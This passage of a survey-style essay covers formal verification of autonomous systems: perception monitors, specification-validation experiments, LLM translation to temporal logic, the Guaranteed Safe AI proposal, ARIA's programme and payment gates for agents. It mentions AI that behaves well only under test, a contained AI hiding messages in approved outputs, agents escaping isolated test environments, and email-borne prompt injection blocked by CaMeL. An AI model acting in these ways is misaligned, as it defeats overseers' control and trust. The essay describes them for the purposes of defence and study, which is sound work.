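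This also gives something close to the missing requirement. If the aircraft is at least 2.7 m to the right of the centreline and pointing at least 12° to the right, the network must output one of those three readings. Because the requirement refers to the aircraft's true position instead of pixels, engineers can test it on any image for which they know that position. According to the researchers, their industry partner uses such statements to help decide what to require of the network.

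The guarantee doesn't depend on error rates or on independence. It holds under glare, in darkness and even when an attacker tampers with the images. However, the monitor often stops the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to calculate the probability that TaxiNet would trigger the monitor. They found that it approaches 1 on long journeys, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the error rates in their paper, the monitor would stop about 8% of journeys by the second reading.

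A deeper limit is that the model of movement leaves out drift. The monitor can work without a sensor of its own only because the starting position and steering commands determine exactly where the modelled aircraft is. A broken network that always reported "centred, pointing straight" would therefore pass the monitor's checks, and the modelled aircraft would stay on the centreline. A real aircraft would eventually drift off in a crosswind, and the camera is there to correct such drift.

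Adding drift to the model would make it more realistic, but then the readings alone might not be enough to rule out danger. The researchers acknowledge that in some systems the weakest assumption permits nothing. They suggest getting the true position from other sensors where possible. The safety argument would then depend on those sensors too.

### Perception contracts

Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, takes an approach between using measured error rates and using no data at all, which he calls approximate abstraction. He too treats the camera and the network as one component, because its correct output is then easy to define as the true position. For each true position, he looks for a set of allowed estimates narrow enough to prove the whole system safe. He then uses simulations to measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside that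 set. Hsieh applied the method to a car that follows its lane, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and a formation of drones.

The braking example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the estimate is never more than 2 m too long. At 20 m/s the vehicle may accelerate only if at least 42.8 m remain, so the controller should require an estimate of at least 44.8 m. The proof then holds for any network that meets the 2 m limit, without a definition of what an obstacle looks like. But someone still has to show that the network always meets the limit, and a test in which 99% of the estimates meet it is not enough. The 2023 paper on assumption generation makes this objection to an earlier version of Hsieh's method, which measures how close the network is to the abstraction but gives no strong guarantee for the system.

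More recent work calls such a limit a *perception contract*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses one during operation. From each observation, the system works out which states it might be in and chooses its action for the riskiest one. The braking vehicle, for example, acts as if the obstacle were at the nearest distance consistent with the image. Earlier contracts of this kind supported proofs that a car stays in its lane. But the researchers check whether the network obeys the contract only on recorded data, because the camera, the network and the environment together are too complex for a proof.

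*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a vehicle's path and its steering corrections together, and accounts for perception error that varies from place to place. In one test, the planned path detoured through a well-lit area, where the estimates are better. The method guarantees safety if the assumed limit on the error is valid. In a comparison on a small autonomous car, it achieved 100% safety, compared with the 93% reported for a previous method. That comparison used 64 laser distance measurements instead of camera images, and the researchers set the error limit from data.

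*Conformal prediction* is a statistical way to choose such a limit, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines it with shielding. In the basic version, engineers take, say, 999 images that were not used in training, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors. If the 990th smallest is 2 m, the error on a new image from the same source will be at most 2 m with a probability of at least 99%. This is true for any network, because a less accurate one gets a wider limit.

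The 99% applies to a single reading, though. Over 40 readings, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit could be as high as 40%, by the union bound. The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same source as the original 999, so if those were all taken by day, it doesn't cover images taken at night.

The same is true of the error limits in the two 2026 studies. Only the monitor built from the weakest assumption gives a guarantee for images unlike those in the data, and that guarantee holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as its model predicts.

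## Can people tell whether a formal specification is right?

Someone has to judge whether a perception contract, or any other specification, requires the right thing. The argument for reducing safety to a few principles is that reviewers can judge a short list better than a whole system. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have tested how well people judge specifications in two experiments with rules for a simulated robot.

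### A rule for a robot near people

Engineers often state such rules in a *temporal logic*, a formal language about what happens over time. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes sequences of steps with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which dates from 2004, adds measured quantities and time limits, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A rule for a warehouse robot might be: always, if a person is within 2 m, speed falls below 0.5 m/s within 1 s. In STL this is

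G(d < 2 → F[0,1](v < 0.5))

where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and v is the robot's speed. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second".

The rule is one line long and looks sensible, but both of these robots obey it:

- One drives at a person at 3 m/s. It covers the last 2 m in two thirds of a second, hits the person at full speed and stops. Its speed has fallen below 0.5 m/s within the second.
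- The other circles a person at 1.5 m/s and brakes to 0.4 m/s for an instant every 0.9 s. At any moment, the next slow instant is less than a second away.

An engineer could try to fix the second problem by requiring a speed below 0.5 m/s whenever a person has been within 2 m throughout the last second. This rules out the circling robot, but not the collision, which happens before the second is up. It also allows a robot to keep its speed by weaving in and out across the 2 m line every 0.9 s, since it is never within 2 m for a whole second. To prevent the collision, the distance in the rule would have to grow with the robot's speed, as it does in the braking example.

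### Judging rules in a game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, explainable or transparent. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors. They then recruited 62 adults, most of them volunteers from the general public and some researchers in formal methods.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home without coming too close to the red players, who never move. For each case, participants saw a map and a set of STL rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them. The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented version in English, and a decision tree.

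On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But the rules guaranteed a win in half the cases, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The format made no significant difference to participants' scores, even though they preferred the English version, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. Knowledge of formal methods helped a little (its correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

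The errors were mostly the dangerous kind, in which participants accepted faulty rules. They usually recognised rules that guarantee a win, but when the rules permitted a loss, they were wrong more often than right. The researchers suspect that many people stopped looking after finding one winning plan. A safety reviewer who did the same would approve the warehouse rule after picturing a robot that slows down, without checking what else the rule allows.

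The rule sets were also short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were a paragraph of text at most, far less than any real system would need.

### Making people show their work

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether teaching methods help. It used a simpler game, in which the robot must reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from stationary opponents. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rule sets as either valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

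One group only read the rules. A second group also had to draw three winning paths for the robot before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, and a program told them whether each path obeyed the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

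All three groups did better than chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The overall score of 65% is not an improvement on the first study's 45%, because participants had one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

The exercise itself may be part of the reason. A single losing path that obeys the rules proves them invalid, but three winning paths are only weak evidence that the rules are valid, because the next path might lose. When the rules were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed them. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the losing paths that the rules also allowed. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

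Both experiments come from the same laboratory, and apparently nobody has published an independent replication. In a related classroom study, *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025), students interpreted LTL formulas with and without a language model's explanations. The study tested whether people understand a formula, which is only part of judging whether it is the right one.

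The results don't transfer directly to professional reviewers. Most participants were new to the subject and had one session with an artificial game, whereas CLEARSY's engineers spent years with the people who had designed the trains. Participants also had to judge whether a game's rules guarantee winning, which a program could check because "winning" has an exact definition in these games. A reduction leaves such checks to the computer. The researchers used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", because they needed correct answers to mark against. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about the proved steps of a reduction, but they are relevant to its top-level requirement, which nobody can check against anything more formal.

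### Where a robot's requirements come from

The problem is growing because people increasingly want to give robots tasks in ordinary language. Such a robot's learned policy is typically a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers train it with rewards or human demonstrations, and neither specifies exactly what the robot must do. The policy can collect its reward in a way nobody intended, or copy an irrelevant habit from the demonstrations. To prove anything about the robot, someone needs a formal requirement, which they can get in three ways.

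Engineers can write a formal specification by hand, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that we expect people to act "reasonably", which is very hard to turn into requirements. Even narrow technical sentences are ambiguous. In an autopilot requirement from Lockheed Martin, "exceeding sensor limits" could mean the moment a reading first passes the limit or every moment the reading is above it. For *Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026), Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues asked three experts to list every reasonable reading of such sentences. The experts found up to 64 for a single requirement on a medical ventilator.

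A program can also infer the requirement from demonstrations. It searches for a formula that fits examples of good behaviour and excludes any examples of bad behaviour it is given, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes. Suppose a robot always passes people at less than 0.48 m/s in 20 recorded runs, all in a narrow corridor. "Slow down near people" fits the recordings, and so does "slow down in corridors". Distinguishing them would take a different recording, such as one of the robot passing a person in an open hall. The inferred formulas can also be hard to read. Siu and colleagues quote one that imposes one of two requirements, depending on whether a quantity z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. An engineer can check that this fits the data, but will struggle to say whether 1.69 is the right threshold for situations outside the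 data.

The third way is to have a language model translate the instruction into a formula. A planner can then construct behaviour that satisfies the formula, so the plan is correct by design. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes one such system, LIMP, and states that its correctness is relative to the translation, the objects it has matched to the words, and its model of the robot's actions. If a user asks for "the mug on the desk" and the system matches those words to a mug on the shelf, the robot will deliver the wrong mug even though its plan provably satisfies the formula.

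### How often language models translate correctly

Translation benchmarks usually compare the model's formula with a reference formula. The two count as equivalent if exactly the same behaviours satisfy both. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,500 LTL formulas from random structures, turned them into English and asked language models to translate them back. They used placeholders such as "proposition 1" instead of facts about the world, so the test covers only the logic.

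*GinSign* (2025) also tests whether each term refers to the right thing in a simulated world. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a purpose-built translator and compares it with older general models. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds aids such as a grammar checker and relevant examples to small models that can run locally.

| Benchmark | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues, logic only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
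| Bayat and colleagues, logic only | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% |
| *GinSign*, logic only | Lang2LTL | 100% |
| *GinSign*, logic and terms | Lang2LTL | 39–74% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | The purpose-built translator | 28% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–15% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 7% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with supporting tools | about 40% |

The rows are not comparable because the sentences differ greatly in difficulty. Lang2LTL's 100% comes from short commands that follow a few patterns, while the random formulas include nested conditions that few people would say aloud. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as formulas become more complex. Some failures were due to poor paraphrases rather than poor translation. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong, and their rewrites raised average scores by 9 to 11 percentage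 points.

The drop in the *GinSign* rows matters more for robots. In the warehouse setting, Lang2LTL got the logic right every time but matched all the terms to the right objects and places in only 39% of cases.

Automatic checks catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86% of the formulas passed checks that they were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 28% had the right meaning, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong.

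Some benchmarks cannot use logical equivalence to check formulas. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also tests formulas on example behaviours that should satisfy or violate them. This test is weaker because a wrong formula can classify every example correctly. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) accepts a formula if it matches the reference exactly or if another language model judges it equivalent, so its figures depend on that model's judgements.

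*SpecGuardBench* (2026) tests more recent models on a related task, in which coding agents turn written software specifications into programs that check for violations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62% for faithfulness to the specification and Claude Opus 5 scored 50%. The task involves ordinary software rather than temporal logic, but the step from words to a formal check is similar.

All of these scores require an answer key, and a user who gives a robot a new instruction doesn't have one, so somebody has to look at the formula. *T3 Planner* (2025) relies on annotators who know formal methods, but the first experiment gives little reason to trust their confidence. Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it. This is sensible, but an English version of the rules didn't help the participants in the 2023 study.

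### Ways to find the flaw

One remedy is to show people behaviours instead of formulas. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates examples that satisfy a formula. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations from a driving standard, and found it useful even though they had a background in logic. There is also some evidence that people find behaviours easier to judge. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of LTL and found that its participants judged single behaviours more accurately than participants in their own study judged whole rule sets. The comparison is rough, because the earlier participants all had some training and only two answers to choose from.

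Mendoza and colleagues choose behaviours so that the user has fewer to judge. Suppose a language model offers two readings of the warehouse rule, one in which the speed must dip below 0.5 m/s and one in which it must stay there. The program looks for a behaviour that satisfies only one of them, such as a robot that slows to 0.4 m/s and then speeds up again beside the person. If the user rejects this behaviour, the program discards the first reading. With many candidates, the program picks behaviours that eliminate about half of them at a time, so the user can narrow a few hundred candidates to one with only eight or nine answers. In tests on real requirements, no requirement needed more than 11 behaviours, compared with a maximum of 93 for an earlier method.

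But the users in these tests were simulated and always answered in line with an expert's formula. A real user who judges each behaviour correctly 95% of the time would get all 11 right only 57% of the time, and one mistake can eliminate the correct formula. The method also can't reveal a flaw that all the candidates share. Both readings of the warehouse rule permit the collision at 3 m/s, so asking the user about behaviours on which the readings differ won't expose it. For 14% of the requirements, the language model produced no acceptable formula in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates for the test, but an ordinary user wouldn't have them.

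Another remedy is to search for behaviours that satisfy the rules but look wrong. STL helps because it measures the margin by which a behaviour satisfies a formula. For example, a robot that slows to 0.49 m/s satisfies "below 0.5" by only 0.01 m/s. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a varied set of generated behaviours that only just obey the rules, but they haven't tested whether this improves accuracy. *SPECOLA* (2026) uses the same measure to pick out the most informative of hundreds of simulated robot runs, and can detect problems that a success rate hides, such as a robot that freezes for a while before finishing its task. But a search near the limits might miss the colliding robot, which could stop well before the second is up and so satisfy the rule by a comfortable margin.

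Programs can search for some defects without human judgement. *STLSat* (2026) presents a faster way to find formulas that contradict each other, and similar methods find rules that are redundant or that never apply. The warehouse rule has none of these defects. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) combines several indirect checks on requirements for dialysis machines, but notes that a formula can pass some of them and still miss part of the intended meaning.

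CLEARSY's book of assumptions gives an accident for every assumption, so reviewers have to consider what would happen if a rule were false or too weak. Asking them only whether the rule looks right would invite a yes. For the 2 m limit in the warehouse rule, a reviewer would have to describe a robot that hits someone despite the limit, and a short calculation finds such a case at 3 m/s. The evidence for this practice is CLEARSY's experience on real projects, since nobody seems to have compared it with ordinary review in an experiment. The practice also depends on somebody thinking of the accident.

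### Easier to check, or only shorter?

Neither experiment found that simpler rule sets were significantly easier to judge. The rule sets ranged from 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and from 43 to 97 in the second. The first study shows a slight trend in favour of simpler rules, which a larger study might confirm. But even the shortest sets were hard for most people to judge, so cutting a specification from a page to a paragraph probably won't make it easy to validate.

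This makes sense, because a reviewer has to judge everything a specification permits, not just read the text. Removing a rule from a list leaves less to read but permits more behaviours. "Never exceed 0.5 m/s" is short and easy to judge, since it concerns one quantity at one moment. The warehouse rule is only a little longer, but the reader has to imagine how speed and distance might change together over time.

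In the earlier cases, reviewers could check only the simpler assumptions well. An engineer can measure whether the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s², or walk along the track to check whether a driver can see a signal from 200 m. A reduction makes validation easier when it replaces a question about all possible behaviours with separate questions like these. For the warehouse robot, that would mean defining a collision, proving that a speed-dependent distance prevents it, and leaving people to check the brakes, the sensors and how fast someone might walk towards the robot. If reviewers receive only the one-line rule and have to decide whether it keeps people safe, the specification is shorter, but most of the difficulty of validating it remains.

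## General-purpose AI: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The robot in the warehouse rule can hurt people only by moving. A general-purpose AI system that writes software, sends messages and gives advice can do harm in more ways than anyone can list in advance. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending the proof method to such systems. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Seshia, whose doubts about specifying perception came up in the TaxiNet case.

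The researchers argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a better argument for theory than for proof, because bridge designers calculate loads and add safety margins without proving that a finished bridge will stand.

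### A model, a specification and a certificate

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the AI, or a single output from it, meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and issues a certificate that others can check.

Suppose an AI decides every five minutes how much power each large battery on an electricity grid should supply. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. The world model would contain the equations that link frequency to supply and demand, and a limit on how fast demand can change. The verifier would accept the AI's decision only if it could prove that the frequency would stay in range for every change in demand within that limit. Otherwise, a simple backup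 controller would take over.

This follows the same pattern as the earlier cases but uses different terms. The specification is the target property, the world model contains the assumptions, and the certificate records the proof. As with a proved monitor, it doesn't matter how the AI arrived at its schedule.

The certificate may give a probability instead of a certainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

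(1 − ε)^n

The grid AI takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a single day is only 75%. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability for a whole year is 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

The new part of the proposal is how much the model must cover. The researchers define it to include every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. If the grid AI can only send numbers to batteries, those effects are electrical, but if it can also email the engineers, the model must include what they might do after reading the email. The researchers suggest treating a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, much as the aircraft proofs allowed for any manoeuvre by the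 intruder within its limits. But if the set contains everything an engineer is able to do, it includes disconnecting a power station, and the verifier can never prove a message safe. Before the verifier can approve any message, someone has to justify a limit on how people will respond to it.

Specifications are also harder to get right for powerful AI. A measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary circumstances but fail once a system searches hard for outputs that score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The braking controller, by contrast, followed a fixed rule and did no such searching.

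### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, and define six levels of world model.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models generated by machine learning and tested against models that scientists have proposed |
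| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Level 5 suits some modest claims, such as the claim that a compression program returns the original data, which is true regardless of conditions in the outside world. The metro models are closest to level 3, because experts checked the assumptions about brakes and wheels but nobody derived those assumptions from physics.

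Machine learning could save the most work at Levels 1 and 2, but accurate prediction is not enough there. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety case must establish the effect of worse visibility on a particular vehicle. The correlation alone does not establish this, because it could partly reflect who drives in fog and how fast.

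The levels for the specification run from 0 to 7.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that an AI assembles from parts audited by people |
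| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad properties |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every situation |

Almost all the specifications in the earlier cases are at level 3. The rule about stop signs, in which a second network decides what counts as a sign, is at level 4. Nobody has come near level 7, and people's wishes may not be consistent enough for anyone to reach it.

The proposal grades verifiers on eleven levels. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that use the system's internal states to find failures. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a figure for how much remains uncovered when the search stops. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough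 for people to read and check.

The researchers want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. The gap between levels 7 and 8 matters because "eventually" can be a very long time. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters. A program that tried a billion of them every second would not finish in any realistic amount of time. Without a figure for coverage, its users would learn little from its having found nothing so far.

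### Can anyone model what the AI might affect?

Critics of the proposal argue that proving something about a description of a system does not prove it about the system itself. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but their proofs covered only the program. No company sells a drone with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Critics conclude that guarantees about physical behaviour are not currently possible, and that models give estimates at best.

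Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. The braking proof requires brakes that deliver at least 5 m/s², but it doesn't require the temperature of each disc. The same reply answers the complaint that nobody could measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. The Flushing proof shows that a conditional guarantee about real trains is possible, so the critics go too far if they rule out all such results. But the method needs a usable bound, and nothing yet provides one for how someone will react to a persuasive message. Even a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, doesn't provide one, though it took 1.4 petabytes of data.

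Dalrymple and colleagues' bolder reply is that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible, since an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict the world. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to consider everything the AI might output. For example, a fraudster can know that some recipients will click on a link without being able to predict what the others will do. The AI's ability to predict may also depend on a network that nobody can audit.

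A stronger argument for the proposal is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. CLEARSY's experience suggests that proof can help with that, since a failed proof exposed a braking hazard that years of discussion had missed, though its engineers could ask the designers how each part of the system worked.

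Hatfield-Dodds also argues that proof tools cannot handle large networks. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and computers store them as rounded numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 comes to 0 instead of 1, so a theorem about exact numbers may be false for the program that runs. This is a sound objection to any plan to prove a large model safe by analysing its parameters. It applies much less to a verifier that checks each output, because such a verifier can be a small program, and VeriPhy's proof dealt with rounding in a small program.

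Third, he argues against using AI to write proved software tools as a replacement for general-purpose AI. He welcomes the tools but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. A user can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and passing each answer to a robot, and a proof about the tool's code doesn't prevent this. Dalrymple and colleagues mention replacing networks with proved software as only one of several options.

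Another dispute is whether one party can rely on a proof supplied by another. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that governments and companies which distrust each other could check one another's certificates, as states verify compliance with nuclear treaties. But a certificate applies to a particular system, and users have to know that it is the one they are using. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet can't find out. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which would mean trusting whoever makes the hardware. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme in this field, still lists the problem as needing further work.

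The proposal's defenders have narrowed their claims. They don't expect to guarantee the safety of chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended to specify. They want to keep a powerful AI contained and release only outputs that a verifier has approved, such as power grid schedules or software proved to meet its specification. Even an approved output might carry a hidden message. If a million schedules would pass, the AI could convey about 20 bits by choosing among them. One proposed remedy is to accept only problems with a provably unique solution, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, but engineers could make the answer unique by asking for, say, the cheapest schedule and adding a rule to break ties.

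This version of the proposal is much easier to defend. It also leaves out most of what people now use general-purpose AI for.

### Two theorems about DNA

Laboratories use machines that assemble custom DNA letter by letter, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues use this risk as an example twice, but they describe a very different guarantee each time.

In the more ambitious version, an AI verifies that the risk of harm from a given sequence stays below a conservative limit. The world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Critics say this means predicting what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell stripped down to a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated, and an infection can last for weeks.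 Hatfield-Dodds describes the task as a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The other passage speaks of machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This needs no theory of disease. Suppose a biosafety board keeps a list of approved sequences, and the machine's control program compares each order with the list before it prints anything. The theorem is then

for every sequence s: if the machine prints s, then s is on the list

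This is the kind of statement about a small program that seL4's developers know how to prove. The remaining assumptions are that the board chose well, that nobody can change the list or bypass the program, and that the hardware follows the program's instructions. The drawback is that researchers could not print a new sequence until the board had approved it. A list of forbidden sequences would restrict them less, but would allow any dangerous sequence that nobody had added.

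Some defenders want a test between these two. A virus must enter human cells to infect them, so a verifier could check each protein that a sequence encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the sequence would pass. This test errs on the side of preventing infection, and would also block some useful gene therapies. But it requires reliable limits on how proteins interact, which biologists can't yet supply for every pair. It also covers only infection, so a gene for a toxin could pass, because a toxin can do damage without a virus entering a cell.

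The critics are right about the first theorem, but their argument doesn't apply to the second. Most of the disagreement comes from using "safe" for both. A proof that the machine follows its list would be useful because it would rule out software faults and many attacks. How much it lowered the risk of a pandemic would depend on the list and on how many machines without such a check remained in use.

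### What ARIA set out to build, and what it funds now

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to develop mathematical languages and software for models and proofs, give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and test the approach in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

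ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part that November. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire most of the required abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It later dropped the second phase of the application trials too, but let projects already under way finish. Those trials were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the premise that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

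Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann also gave up the programme's larger aim of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

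In practice, this work focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams that use AI to build security-critical software and prove that it meets its specification. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and verify software for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for one week, and the last week is for review and choosing the next target. The attacks are included because, according to the call, a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so the first attacks would come in mid-October.

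The choice of software fits the critics' argument about models. ARIA reasons that an attack made only by sending data to a program has a limited set of routes, all of which engineers can in principle describe. It excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, which involve people or objects that are harder to model. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime.

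AI already helps with the proofs. ARIA cites a benchmark in which ordinary language models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. A small checker tests each proof, so nobody needs to trust the model that found it. However, the models did not have to write the specifications. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme is research into ways to help people review them.

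The results so far are mostly groundwork, and none is yet a general-purpose AI with a guarantee about its effects on the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory projects, many in abstract mathematics. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The research company Galois is developing a benchmark that should show where AI goes wrong in reasoning about code.

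### A rule that an agent cannot break

A more modest approach is to check what an AI agent does instead of modelling what follows from it. Suppose a bank lets a language model handle customers' requests, and one of its rules is "no payment above £500 without the customer's approval". Engineers put a small program, the gate, between the model and the payment system. When the model requests a payment of amount x to payee p, the gate sends it only if

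x ≤ 500, or the customer has approved exactly x to p

and it deletes each approval once it has used it. The proof is the same induction as for a proved monitor, with requests in place of control cycles, and it holds even if the model is confused or under an attacker's control.

The proof assumes that the gate is the only way to make a payment and that the model cannot create approvals. Such assumptions can fail. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents reached external systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. A proof that assumed isolation would not have covered those cases.

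The rule also has a gap, because an agent can make three payments of £400 without approval. Engineers can close it by having the gate keep a daily total and require approval for any payment that would take the total past £500. The corrected rule is just as easy to prove, but somebody has to notice the gap first. The gate can also verify that the customer pressed "approve", but not that the model described the payment accurately beforehand.

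A group from Google and ETH Zurich presented a more general system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It protects agents from instructions hidden in the text they read. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails but cannot act. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and applies the security rules before every action. If an email contains the instruction "use this account number instead", a rule can block the payment because the number came from an email. On a set of test tasks such as managing email and bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

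AgentSpec, a 2025 rule language from Singapore Management University, attaches a condition and a response to particular actions. For example, a rule can require an agent to ask the user before deleting a file. In tests, AgentSpec rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by code-running agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. When a language model wrote the household rules instead, they caught about 71% of the hazards. These figures come from chosen test cases, and any harm that no rule covers still gets through.

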